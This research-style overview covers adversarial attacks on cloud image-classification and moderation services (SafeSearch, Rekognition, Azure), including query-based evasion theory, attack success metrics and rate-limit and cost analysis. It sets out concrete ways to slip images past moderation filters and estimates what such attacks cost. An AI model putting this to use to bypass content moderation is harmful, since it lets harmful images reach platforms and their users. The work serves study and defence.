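# Security research on machine-learning services hosted by large cloud providers

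## What a hosted classification service is and why security researchers test it

A hosted classification service is a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, that a company runs on its own computers and lets customers use over the internet. For example, a customer's program might send a photograph and get back "street" or "adult content: unlikely". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell such services. They are part of what *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls machine learning as a service, meaning cloud platforms on which customers train, evaluate or use models, typically paying per query. A customer's program sends inputs and receives the classifier's answers through an interface called a prediction API. The API does not disclose the model's structure or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers.

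Researchers have attacked these services since at least 2017. Some try to make the classifier give a wrong answer, while others look for security flaws in the software, accounts and shared machines around it. The difference is easiest to see by following one image through a service.

### The path of one image

Suppose a seller uploads a photograph to an online marketplace that screens images with SafeSearch, the part of Google's Cloud Vision service that detects explicit content. The first layer is the marketplace's application. It determines whether to check the file, encodes the file as text so it can go in a web request, and specifies which Cloud Vision feature to run. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* is just over a dozen lines long. For a larger file, the application can send a web address instead, and Google's servers fetch the picture.

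The request also carries an access token and a project ID, which identify the customer to Google's systems. Anyone with a valid token can send queries in the customer's name and at the customer's expense. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the overview of a competing service, describes similar access controls, in which an administrator grants colleagues access by assigning them roles.

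Providers also limit how fast customers can send requests. By default, Google Cloud allows each project 1,800 Vision requests a minute, counted across all the project's applications and IP addresses. Google says one reason for its quotas is to protect other customers from overload. Microsoft limits image and text moderation to 5 requests a second on its lower tier and 1,000 every ten seconds on its higher one.

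Next, software turns the file into a grid of pixels. Google's service accepts about ten formats, including JPEG and PDF. According to Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*, it returns an error for files over 20 MB and reads only the first frame of an animated GIF. It shrinks images of more than 75 million pixels when they are sent for text recognition, and otherwise works from the original. Microsoft's image service accepts files of up to 4 MB, between 50 and 7,200 pixels on a side.

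Only now does the image reach the model. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, writes the model as a function F that turns an image x into a list of scores, one for each possible label. The top label C(x) is the one with the highest score:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

Most details of F are trade secrets. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) write in *Old Tricks, New Models* that Amazon and Google publish too little about their moderation models for outsiders to characterise them.

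The form of the answer varies. SafeSearch covers five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) and gives each a likelihood in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google's general labelling feature returns numerical scores, such as 0.87 for "Street" and 0.71 for "Alley" for one picture in a sample answer from Google Cloud. Amazon's image service, Rekognition, attaches a confidence percentage to each moderation label. By default, it omits labels below 50%, according to *ModerationLabel* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Microsoft rates images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, giving each a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6, according to its *Harm categories*.

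All these layers run on computers that many customers share. Tenant isolation uses a mixture of permissions, software barriers and network rules to keep other customers from reaching the marketplace's photographs or the provider's own systems.

The service finally returns its answer to the marketplace's application, which decides whether to block the picture using a rule the marketplace has chosen. Google's sample answer rates violence "likely" and racy content "possible". A marketplace that blocks anything rated "likely" or higher would stop that picture, while one that blocks only "very likely" would put it on sale.

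### Flaws in the model and flaws in the service

Two invented mishaps on this path show what researchers are looking for.

A seller might want to list a gory poster on a marketplace that forbids such images and screens photographs with SafeSearch. The seller scatters black and white dots over the photograph. Buyers can still see what it shows, but SafeSearch now rates violence "unlikely" and the listing goes up. The access token was valid, the decoder read the file correctly, and the rest of the software ran as its engineers intended. The error comes from what the model has learned, so it is a model-level flaw. The seller's trick is called evasion, which means altering an input so that a classifier gives it the wrong label.

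In the other, someone uploads a damaged TIFF file. The decoder uses the width written in the file without checking it, reads past the end of the image in memory, and returns an error message containing part of another shop's photograph, all without the model running. This is a service-level flaw, a weakness in the software, access control or infrastructure through which the provider offers the model, and here it breaks tenant isolation.

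An engineer can find the faulty line in the decoder, correct it and check that the leak has gone. With the dotted poster there is no such line to correct. The provider can retrain the model on dotted images or filter the dots out, but neither step shows that the model will resist other patterns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that underpin some cryptography, so engineers adopt defences because they appear to work. The taxonomy also draws the same boundary between kinds of attack, covering those on models and leaving those on the platforms beneath them to conventional cybersecurity.

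Conventional cybersecurity tracks such flaws with CVEs, which are public identifiers for specific known vulnerabilities. It rates their severity from 0 to 10 with CVSS, a standard scoring method.

Some failures belong to neither category. If the marketplace plays animated GIFs in full but relies on a check of only the first frame, a seller can put a harmless picture first and anything after it. The model labels the frame correctly and the service works as documented, so the flaw is in the customer's application.

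### What a tester sees, and what counts as success

Most outside research on these services consists of black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. NIST defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users already have.

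Black-box access varies in how much the output reveals. Soft-label output includes confidence scores, while hard-label output gives only the label. Scores let a tester see progress before the label changes. If a change to the picture moves the score for "violence" from 0.91 to 0.84, the tester knows to keep going in that direction. With hard-label output, the same change has no visible effect. SafeSearch's verbal scale and Microsoft's four severity levels fall in between, since a change shows up only when it moves the result from one step to the next.

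The same service can also be soft-label for one person and hard-label for another. A researcher with a Rekognition account sees confidence percentages, while a seller on a site that uses Rekognition learns only whether the listing appeared. Research done from an account therefore assumes more information than many real attackers would have, though a seller could open an account and test there first.

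Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of eligible inputs on which the attack changes the answer as intended. Everything depends on "eligible". Alecci and colleagues, who tested the image-moderation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, count only images that a service flags as unsafe before any alteration. Writing f(x) for the service's decision on image x, and T(x) for the image after an alteration T, they define

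$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

Amazon's service flagged 962 of 1,000 pornographic images. Turning the pictures grey got 17 of those 962 past the service, a rate of 1.77%. The rate excludes the 38 images that the service missed unaltered, although a customer would presumably care about those too.

The success rate also depends on how the researchers defined "unsafe", because neither Amazon nor Google returns a plain "safe" or "unsafe". Alecci and colleagues treated an Amazon answer as unsafe if it contained any moderation label, and a Google answer as unsafe if any category they considered came back "likely" or "very likely". A customer who used a different rule would see a different success rate for the same pictures. To keep attacks from succeeding just by ruining the image, they compared services at fixed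 levels of similarity to the original for alterations of adjustable strength, such as blur and noise.

Goodman counted successes differently, testing 100 photographs of cats and treating an attack as successful if the top label was no longer "cat". Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the photographs before they were altered. Goodman describes no step that removes the other 42, and without one, an attack that changed nothing would score 42%. Readers need to know what each paper divided by before they can compare success rates.

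### Why these services attract researchers

Access is cheap and open to almost anyone. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists moderation checks at a tenth of a cent each for the first million images in a month. Since July 2025, new customers have received up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 checks. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, new customers have been unable to use bulk image analysis or streaming video since 30 April 2026, but they can still use the other features.

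Such prices affect which attacks are practical. Goodman cites an earlier method that needed an average of 104,342 queries per successful altered image, and calls the cost of so many requests very high. At Amazon's list price, they cost about $104. Few people would pay that to get one picture past a filter, but a research group might well pay it to study the filter. Price still affects which services get the most scrutiny. Alecci and colleagues made around 600,000 queries and ran their larger experiments only on OpenAI's moderation service, which is free.

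One model also serves many customers. Clients named in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* include CoStar, a commercial property company that processes more than 150,000 uploaded images a day, the photo site Flickr, and Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company with 100 million users. An alteration that fools the shared model has a fair chance of working against all of them, though customers set their own thresholds and can adapt the moderation model with as few as 20 of their own labelled images.

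Some of those customers use the service's answer to decide what to accept, so a wrong label can let through something harmful or block something legitimate. Cloudinary, which stores and manages images for other companies, offers a moderation feature that uses Rekognition to approve or reject each upload. A rejected image stays out of the customer's library unless someone overrides the decision. Amazon sells a related product, Face Liveness, that checks a short selfie video to keep impostors out of an app. Microsoft suggests its own service for school software and for screening the prompts that people type into generative AI systems.

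Providers also sell human review alongside the classifier. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes how a customer can send predictions below a chosen confidence threshold to human reviewers. This helps with doubtful cases but misses altered images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Only AWS's other option, reviewing a random sample, could catch those. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a moderation API should be one part of a layered process and never a security boundary by itself.

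The models are also worth stealing because training one takes data, computing power and expertise. A competitor can try to avoid that expense through model extraction, which uses the service's answers to build a copy. The training data may be sensitive too. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's answers to judge whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. Query access can be enough for both attacks.

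Goodman, who worked at a laboratory of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also saw a need for testing because people were trusting the cloud for protection it did not provide. Attackers usually compute an evasive image from the model's parameters, which show how to change each pixel to push the answer towards an error. Customers of a cloud service cannot see the parameters, which creates what Goodman called a "(false) sense of security". An attacker can instead train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, compute the altered image on that, and send the image to the real service, hoping it makes the same error. Goodman expected this to work because the big services probably reuse the early layers of well-known public networks, and reported success on four commercial services with two queries per image.

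Much of the argument depends on that expectation about public networks, which was an assumption. Earlier work by some of Alecci's group found that surrogate attacks weaken when the stand-in model differs from the target in training data, architecture or class balance. Zhao and colleagues credit black-box access with some inherent protection against copying, and point out that a provider can monitor queries for suspicious patterns or add noise to its answers. Hiding the parameters makes some attacks harder, but it offers much less protection against someone who inverts the colours of a picture and submits it, because that attack doesn't require the parameters.

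### Who does the testing

University groups such as Alecci's, based in Luxembourg and Padua, mostly work as customers, so they see only their own requests and the service's answers. They can rarely establish why an attack worked, but others can repeat their tests, at least until the provider changes the model.

A provider's own team can have access to the parameters, training data, source code and logs of its employer's models, which lets it run white-box tests. According to NIST, the main purpose of such tests is to find out how a system holds up against the worst-case attacker. When the same team tests a rival's service, it has only the access available to outsiders. Goodman, who worked at Baidu, itself a seller of cloud services, tested Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm Clarifai through their public interfaces. In *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public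 Cloud*, Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) wanted providers to make this work routine by training staff, testing robustness before release and detecting attacks afterwards. They also asserted that neither cloud companies nor traditional security firms paid much attention to attacks on models, but they cited only the lead author's own papers for this, and the claim is now six years old.

Independent vulnerability researchers generally start with an ordinary account, as academics do, but they concentrate on flaws in the service's permissions, file handling and barriers between customers. Providers' disclosure rules commonly let researchers use two accounts of their own to show that a barrier fails, but require them to stop before reaching a real customer's data.

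## Theory: how a classifier can be fooled through queries alone

A classifier's parameters determine which small changes to an image will alter its label, but a black-box tester cannot see those parameters. The theory of query attacks concerns how much of this hidden information a tester needs and how many queries it takes to get it.

### The evasion problem

Treat an image x as a list of d numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. C(x) is again the top label. The evasion problem is to find a change Δ such that

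$$C(x+\Delta)\neq C(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The norm ‖Δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, so ε limits how much each number can change. Some researchers limit the Euclidean length of Δ instead, which caps the combined size of all the changes. In either case, x + Δ must still be a valid image. The problem as stated is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. The targeted version, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label, is harder.

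An attacker who knows the model's parameters can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) formulates it as a search for the image within ε of the original that maximises the loss L, a number that rises as the model's score for the correct label falls. The gradient of L is a list of d slopes, one for each number in the image. Standard attacks step in the direction of the gradient and move the image back within ε of the original whenever a step takes it too far.

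### A linear example

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset, and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is positive or negative. Take weights (3, −2, 1), an offset of −0.6 and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The score is

$$3(0.5)-2(0.5)+1(0.2)-0.6=0.1$$

To push the score down, an attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. Moving each by 0.05 gives (0.45, 0.55, 0.15) and a score of −0.2, so the label changes. In general, the most damaging change within the limit moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

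$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here that is 0.05 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.3. The sum has one term for every input, so it grows with the size of the image even though no single input moves any further. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this central to its account of why classifiers are easy to fool. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score shifts by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only about 0.015 if the weights are similar in size, because most of the small changes cancel out.

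Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change to the image, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

Deep networks are not linear, but close to a given image the gradient acts like the weights of a linear model, and moving each value by ε according to the sign of its slope often works on them too. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that explanation. An image and its altered copy lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response changed slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The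 attack can still work under these conditions because a function can change slope many times and still rise overall.

An attacker also doesn't need to know every sign. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and altered each in a single step with ε = 0.05. They used the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the altered photographs. In a linear model, the random signs would cancel on average and leave a fifth of the full shift, which was apparently enough for most of these images.

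A black-box tester therefore needs to get somewhat more than half the signs right, preferably those that matter most. The three ways to do this are to take the signs from another model, estimate them from scores, or infer them from labels.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

A tester who has a surrogate model can read the signs off its parameters and hope that they match the target's. If the surrogate for the linear example has weights (2, −1, −1), its third sign is wrong. The resulting change still lowers the target's score by 0.05 × (3 + 2 − 1) = 0.2, from 0.1 to −0.1, which changes the label. If the first sign were wrong instead, the effects would cancel and the score would stay at 0.1. Agreement matters most for the inputs with the largest weights in the target.

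Goodman, whose two-query attack on commercial services relied on transfer, tried to make transfer more likely. He took ResNet-152, a public image network, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained only the last layer. He then looked for alterations that changed the extracted features as well as the label, since he expected commercial services to share those features. He also inferred that refining an alteration for too long fits it to the surrogate's peculiarities and makes it transfer less well. Goodman noted that few public models recognised pornography or violence, which limits the method's use against moderation services.

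Transfer may work better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a larger one trained to resist altered images. Images made to fool the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the resistant one, while images made to fool the resistant network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. The mathematics does not guarantee that two separately trained models will agree on enough signs, so a tester can find out whether images transfer only by querying the target.

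### Estimating the gradient from scores

Soft-label output lets a tester measure the slopes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, nudged the image a small distance h in each direction along v, a change to one value or to several, and compared the results:

$$\text{slope along } v\approx\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}$$

This takes two queries per slope, so measuring all 150,528 slopes of a 224 × 224 image would take 301,056 queries. They would cost about $301 at Amazon's list price for moderation checks, and would take nearly three hours at Google's default limit. These queries give the gradient at only one point, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues worked on a larger input of 299 × 299 pixels, which would require 536,406 queries. They made the attack practical by updating a few values at a time, beginning with the important pixels, and by searching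 over a coarser version of the change.

Structured searches save queries mainly because a rough gradient is good enough. If a tester measures the slope along k random directions, the best estimate captures, on average, a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the standard least-squares method gives the most precise estimate of this kind, and that the leading score-based attack of the time was almost equivalent to it. These results seemed to leave no room for improvement.

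The proof, however, assumes that the tester knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, the gradient at each step resembles the one from the previous step, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. Treating each block of 8 × 8 pixels as one value per colour reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 2,352, and the naive query count from 301,056 to 4,704.

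Using both regularities, Ilyas and his co-authors cut the average number of queries on one ImageNet classifier from 1,735 to 1,117, and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%. The query averages cover only successful attacks, so the newer method's average includes harder images on which the older method failed. On the images where the older method succeeded, the newer one averaged 703 queries.

This works only if the scores respond to small changes in the input. Rounding and noise hide the difference if h is too small, and the result no longer describes the slope at x if h is too large.

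### Finding the boundary from labels alone

Hard-label output changes only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with one label from images with another, so the quantity a tester would like to improve jumps instead of changing smoothly, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains. The way round this is to measure distance instead of score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, follow earlier work in defining

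$$g(v)=\min\{r>0 : C(x+rv)\neq y\}$$

where y is the correct label. This is how far one must travel from x along direction v before the label changes. The values for the linear example show why it is useful. When every entry of v is +1 or −1, r is the change to each input.

| Direction v | Change in score per unit of r | g(v) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1, −1) | −6 | 0.017 |
| (−1, +1, +1) | −4 | 0.025 |
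| (−1, −1, −1) | −2 | 0.050 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0 | never reaches the boundary |

The distance g(v) shrinks as the important signs become correct. The tester has turned yes-or-no answers into a number to minimise, and solves the evasion problem by finding one of these directions with g(v) ≤ ε.

Measuring g(v) means repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Liu and colleagues put the number of queries at about 20 for a precision of 0.001. Checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query, made at the current distance along the new direction. If the classifier already gives the wrong label there, the boundary is closer in that direction. The tester learns whether g rises or falls, but not by how much.

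Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked out what that missing information costs. When a tester combines the signs from q random perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of g is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

Full slopes would give a squared cosine of q/d, so for large q a sign contributes about 64% as much as a slope. But a slope takes about 20 queries, while a sign takes one. With 200 queries, an attacker can measure either 10 slopes, for a squared cosine of 10/d, or 200 signs, for about 128/d. Even with signs, the cosine is only about 0.03 for a 224 × 224 image, so the search has to rely on many weakly informative estimates.

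Xu and colleagues speed this up with momentum, carrying over part of the movement from earlier steps. They prove that the gap between the current distance and the best achievable one shrinks at a rate of O(1/T²) after T steps, so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof requires a gradient estimate that is right on average and a limit on step size. The rates proven for the general method they adapt depend on convexity and smoothness conditions that someone who sees only labels cannot check for a commercial model. Xu and colleagues also let the tester add a surrogate model's gradient to the random directions, combining boundary search with transfer.

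### What the theorems on sign-flipping search establish

Another group of label-only attacks doesn't estimate a gradient. RayS, the best known, searches among directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. It flips the signs in a large block of the image, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues offer five theorems about this kind of search and present them as the first proof that it can approach the result of an attacker who knows the gradient.

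They begin with random search. Suppose a tester draws m sign patterns at random and wants at least one to have a cosine of ζ or more with the gradient. The chance of success is at least 1 − δ if

$$m\ge -(\ln\delta)\,e^{Cd\zeta^2}$$

for some constant C of at least 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, has 3,072 values. With C = 1, an even chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 requires about 1.5 × 10¹³ queries.

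That figure is very loose. The proof's steps give half the exponent in the stated theorem, which would yield about 3.2 million with C = 1. Both numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem does not fix C. A bell-curve approximation gives a requirement of roughly 50 million draws, which is still far too many to be practical.

Random search is also a poor model of RayS, which builds on each success instead of starting over. In a linear model, a tester who starts from a direction that reaches the boundary could correct every sign in a single pass over the 3,072 values. Real attacks also stop well before every sign is correct. Liu and his co-authors cite earlier work in which the correct signs for the top 20–30% of the gradient were enough for success rates above 70%. On a standard network with ε = 0.05, their own attack changed the labels of 55% of 200 ImageNet photographs within 50 queries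 and 97.5% within 1,000. They also report success on commercial services with few queries.

The second theorem covers the block-by-block search itself. If d* is the final direction, its agreement with the signs of the gradient satisfies

$$\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)\cdot d^{*}\ \ge\ \frac{\|\nabla L\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi)$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute slopes, and G_max is an upper limit on any one of them. The fraction can reach d, meaning perfect agreement, if all the slopes are equally steep, but it is much smaller if a few dominate. The term ϖ is the total error over all rounds from choosing a less useful block than the best one available.

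The proof assumes that the loss is smooth near the image, that flipping a block changes it by no more than a fixed multiple of the block's size, that the boundary is locally flat, and that the selection errors are small. It depends most on the last assumption. If ϖ reaches 1, the right-hand side falls to zero and the proof gives no useful result. A tester who sees only labels cannot measure ϖ.

The third theorem concerns the starting direction, which Liu and colleagues build from the photograph's mix of broad and fine patterns, without any queries. They prove that this direction matches the gradient's signs more often than chance if models are, on average, more sensitive to the kinds of pattern that vary most in natural photographs. The advantage can be slight. For example, a correlation of 0.1 between the starting direction and the gradient would make about 53% of the signs right instead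 of 50%.

Their evidence for the premise is uneven. All the models they tested were most sensitive to the brightness channel, where the correlation between photographs and model sensitivity was 0.81 for one network and 0.70 for another, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. In the two colour channels, the correlation for ResNet-50 was above 0.9. The starting direction still worked well on ResNet-50, reaching the boundary at an average change of 0.078 per value, compared with 0.315 for the best random-noise start.

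The last two theorems compare ways of dividing up the image. RayS splits it at fixed midpoints, while the new method groups neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting direction. If the gradient's signs form contiguous blocks and the starting direction matches them slightly better than chance, the new method gets at least as many signs right on average as RayS after any number of queries. It also needs fewer queries overall when each block of the gradient overlaps only a few groups.

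The gradients that Liu and his co-authors measured do not fit these conditions well. Among the steepest 2% of slopes, the sign changed about every pixel in convolutional networks and every two pixels in vision transformers, the two main designs of image classifier. They call this "gradient shattering" and argue that it hurts fixed splitting more than their own method. But they also counted more than 50,000 sign blocks in the gradient, against 6,000 to 20,000 groups in the starting direction, so flipping whole groups cannot reproduce the gradient's full sign pattern. The theorems therefore give a reason to prefer one search over another, but they do not show that either can recover the full gradient with few queries.

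### Lower limits on the number of queries

The results so far concern what an attacker can achieve, but a defender would rather know the minimum number of queries any attack needs to succeed. According to *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), theoretical work had mostly examined whether adversarial examples exist, not how hard they are to find.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived such a minimum. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning method, but not the training data. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering images that causes at least half the errors possible with full knowledge of the model. Let p be the largest share of the classifiers that training might have produced on which any single rule would succeed, and κ the permitted chance of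 failure. Then

$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

The limit holds because each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of rules the attacker can choose between. The logarithm can keep this limit low. If the best rule works on one possible classifier in a million, and κ is 1%, the formula gives a minimum of only 20 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke obtained stronger limits for artificial tasks. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, with data on two parallel lines, the number of queries an attack needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. This shows that a model with exploitable errors can still require many queries to attack. The result does not give a safe query limit for commercial image classifiers, which are more complex and trained on different kinds of data.

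### From the theorems to a deployed service

The theorems treat the classifier as a fixed function of continuous numbers, but in a deployed service the image passes through other software first. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, point out that JPEG compression can remove part of an alteration before the model receives it. An 8-bit file also cannot store a change smaller than 1/255, so a tester may be unable to submit the tiny changes needed to estimate slopes.

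Resizing causes a further mismatch. Researchers often alter an image after shrinking it to the model's input size, which an outsider may not know. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million values, and the service may discard most of them when it shrinks the image. Wu and colleagues found that earlier studies had given their attacks such advantages without acknowledging it. For instance, the method Ilyas and colleagues used could send pixel values below 0 or above 255 while estimating the gradient, but cloud services reject such images.

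The number of queries also doesn't show how long an attack takes. Wu and his co-authors give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds, so 1,000 queries sent one after another would take between 8 and 33 minutes, though a tester can send many at once. The theorems don't account for the possibility that the provider updates the model or blocks the account during that time.

Finally, the limit ε is only a stand-in for what an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity between images an open question. The dots on the gory poster can be obvious, so a proof that no change within ε fools the classifier would not keep the poster off the site. Conversely, an untargeted attack counts as a success if it changes the label from one dog breed to another, which makes no difference to a marketplace screening for violence.

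## Laboratory experiments on replicas of cloud services

When an altered image fails to fool a commercial service, an outsider usually cannot tell why. JPEG compression may have erased the alteration, the resizing software may have skipped the altered pixels, or the model may be robust to the change. Researchers can separate these causes by running their own model behind a similar interface. They can keep the model fixed, turn one processing step on or off, and send the same images again, without the risk that a provider will update the model or block their account partway through. However, they have to guess which model and processing steps the provider uses.

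Most laboratory studies attack a model directly on the researcher's own computer instead of through an interface, which is faster and cheaper. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Two papers can therefore report success rates for the same attack after testing it on quite different problems.

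### The DeepAPI experiment

Wu and colleagues argue that some of these assumptions are mistakes. They list six earlier papers whose attacks relied on access that a cloud customer does not have, including the papers that introduced the three attacks Wu and colleagues later tested.

Some researchers altered the image after resizing it, some never encoded it as a file, and others sent invalid pixel values.

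Encoding matters because JPEG discards detail. It represents each 8 × 8 pixel block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step size for a fine pattern is 20, a change that raises its strength from 0 to 6 disappears, because 6 rounds back to 0. JPEG generally uses larger steps for finer patterns, so faint pixel-by-pixel noise is especially likely to disappear.

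To measure the combined effect, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an open-source image classification service, and ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. DeepAPI offers three public networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception v3) and can return either scores or labels alone. Since the networks are public, the researchers could attack them locally and then again through DeepAPI. They used 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and limited attacks to 1,000 queries per image and a change of ε = 0.05.

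The experiments included three attacks that use scores. SimBA changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, the Square Attack tries square patches, and the Bandits attack is the gradient-estimation method of Ilyas and colleagues. SimBA succeeded on about 5% of images on both DeepAPI and the local models, and most of its runs used up all 1,000 queries. The Square Attack succeeded less often on DeepAPI than on the local models and needed more queries. The Bandits attack also had a significantly lower success rate on DeepAPI. SimBA's similar results in both settings are weak evidence that realistic processing doesn't hinder attacks, because its success rate was too low to fall much.

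Wu and colleagues attribute the two declines to resizing. A full-size photograph gives the Square Attack a larger space to search. The Bandits attack becomes less effective because resizing ignores some pixels, so changing those pixels has no effect on the scores. The resizing method they name is bilinear interpolation, which in its simplest form computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 × 224 in this way uses at most 4 × 50,176 = 200,704 pixels, less than 2% of the total, whereas shrinking a 448 × 448 image can use every pixel. The explanation therefore fits large photographs better than small ones, for which the loss of detail in encoding may matter more. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the move from the local models to DeepAPI introduced encoding and resizing together.

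The revised paper, subtitled *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, describes the work as attacks on cloud APIs, but Wu and colleagues attacked only DeepAPI. They queried Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, a smaller commercial image service, solely to measure response times. They found that an attack can be much less effective when the attacker reaches the model by a realistic route, but they did not test how well Google's model resists attacks.

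### Time and rate limits

Wu and colleagues note that a local model running on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second. An attack that uses 1,000 queries therefore takes less than ten seconds per image, against 8 to 33 minutes on a cloud service that answers them one after another. Providers also cap the number of queries per second. If a is the average time per answer and r is the cap, then n queries take at least

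$$t \ge n\cdot\max\left(a,\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Sending queries in parallel reduces the average time per query, though the size of the reduction depends on the provider. A single query to Google Cloud Vision took 447 milliseconds, while 20 sent together took an average of 56 milliseconds each. DeepAPI's average fell from 539 to 84 milliseconds. Imagga's fell only from 1,688 to 1,099 milliseconds, so parallel queries would shorten an attack there much less.

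Most attacks use each answer to choose the next query, so an attacker cannot send all 1,000 queries at once. One solution is to attack several images at the same time. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the total time to about a fifth without much effect on success rates or query counts. Another is to try several changes to the same image at once, but they had to redesign the attacks to do this. Time also limited the researchers. Their tests on 100 images took 120 hours, and they estimated that 1,000 images could take more than 50 days.

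Rate limits set a minimum time for an attack, even when the attacker sends queries in parallel. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, September 2025) gives the default limits for Azure Face, Microsoft's face-recognition service, as 20 queries a minute on the free tier and 10 a second on paid tiers. Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* still lists those figures, along with a maximum of 200 a second across all of a customer's Face resources in one region.

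For Amazon Rekognition, Kaznacheev and colleagues gave limits of 25 to 100 queries a second for image operations such as face detection, and 5 a second for operations on stored collections of faces. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists 100 a second for one group of image operations and 50 for another in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 25 and 5 in other regions. The table gives the shortest time in which one account could send a given number of queries at these rates. The Google row uses Cloud Vision's default limit of 1,800 queries a minute.

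| Service and default limit | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free: 20 a minute | 50 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Azure Face, paid: 10 a second | 1 min 40 s | 16 min 40 s |
| Rekognition: 5 a second | 3 min 20 s | 33 min 20 s |
| Rekognition: 25 a second | 40 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Google Cloud Vision: 30 a second | 33 s | 5 min 33 s |
| Rekognition: 100 a second | 10 s | 1 min 40 s |

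Kaznacheev and colleagues argue that these limits make large query-based attacks slow and expensive. Their argument holds up for the free tier, but much less well for paid accounts. An attacker who waits for each answer sends between 0.5 and 2 queries a second, well below every paid limit in the table, so the constraint is the response time. The limits matter once the attacker sends queries in parallel, but even then 10,000 queries at 5 a second take little more than half an hour. Money is hardly an obstacle either, since 10,000 moderation checks cost $10 at Amazon's list price. Customers can also ask for more capacity. Microsoft asks what they use the service for and decides case by case.

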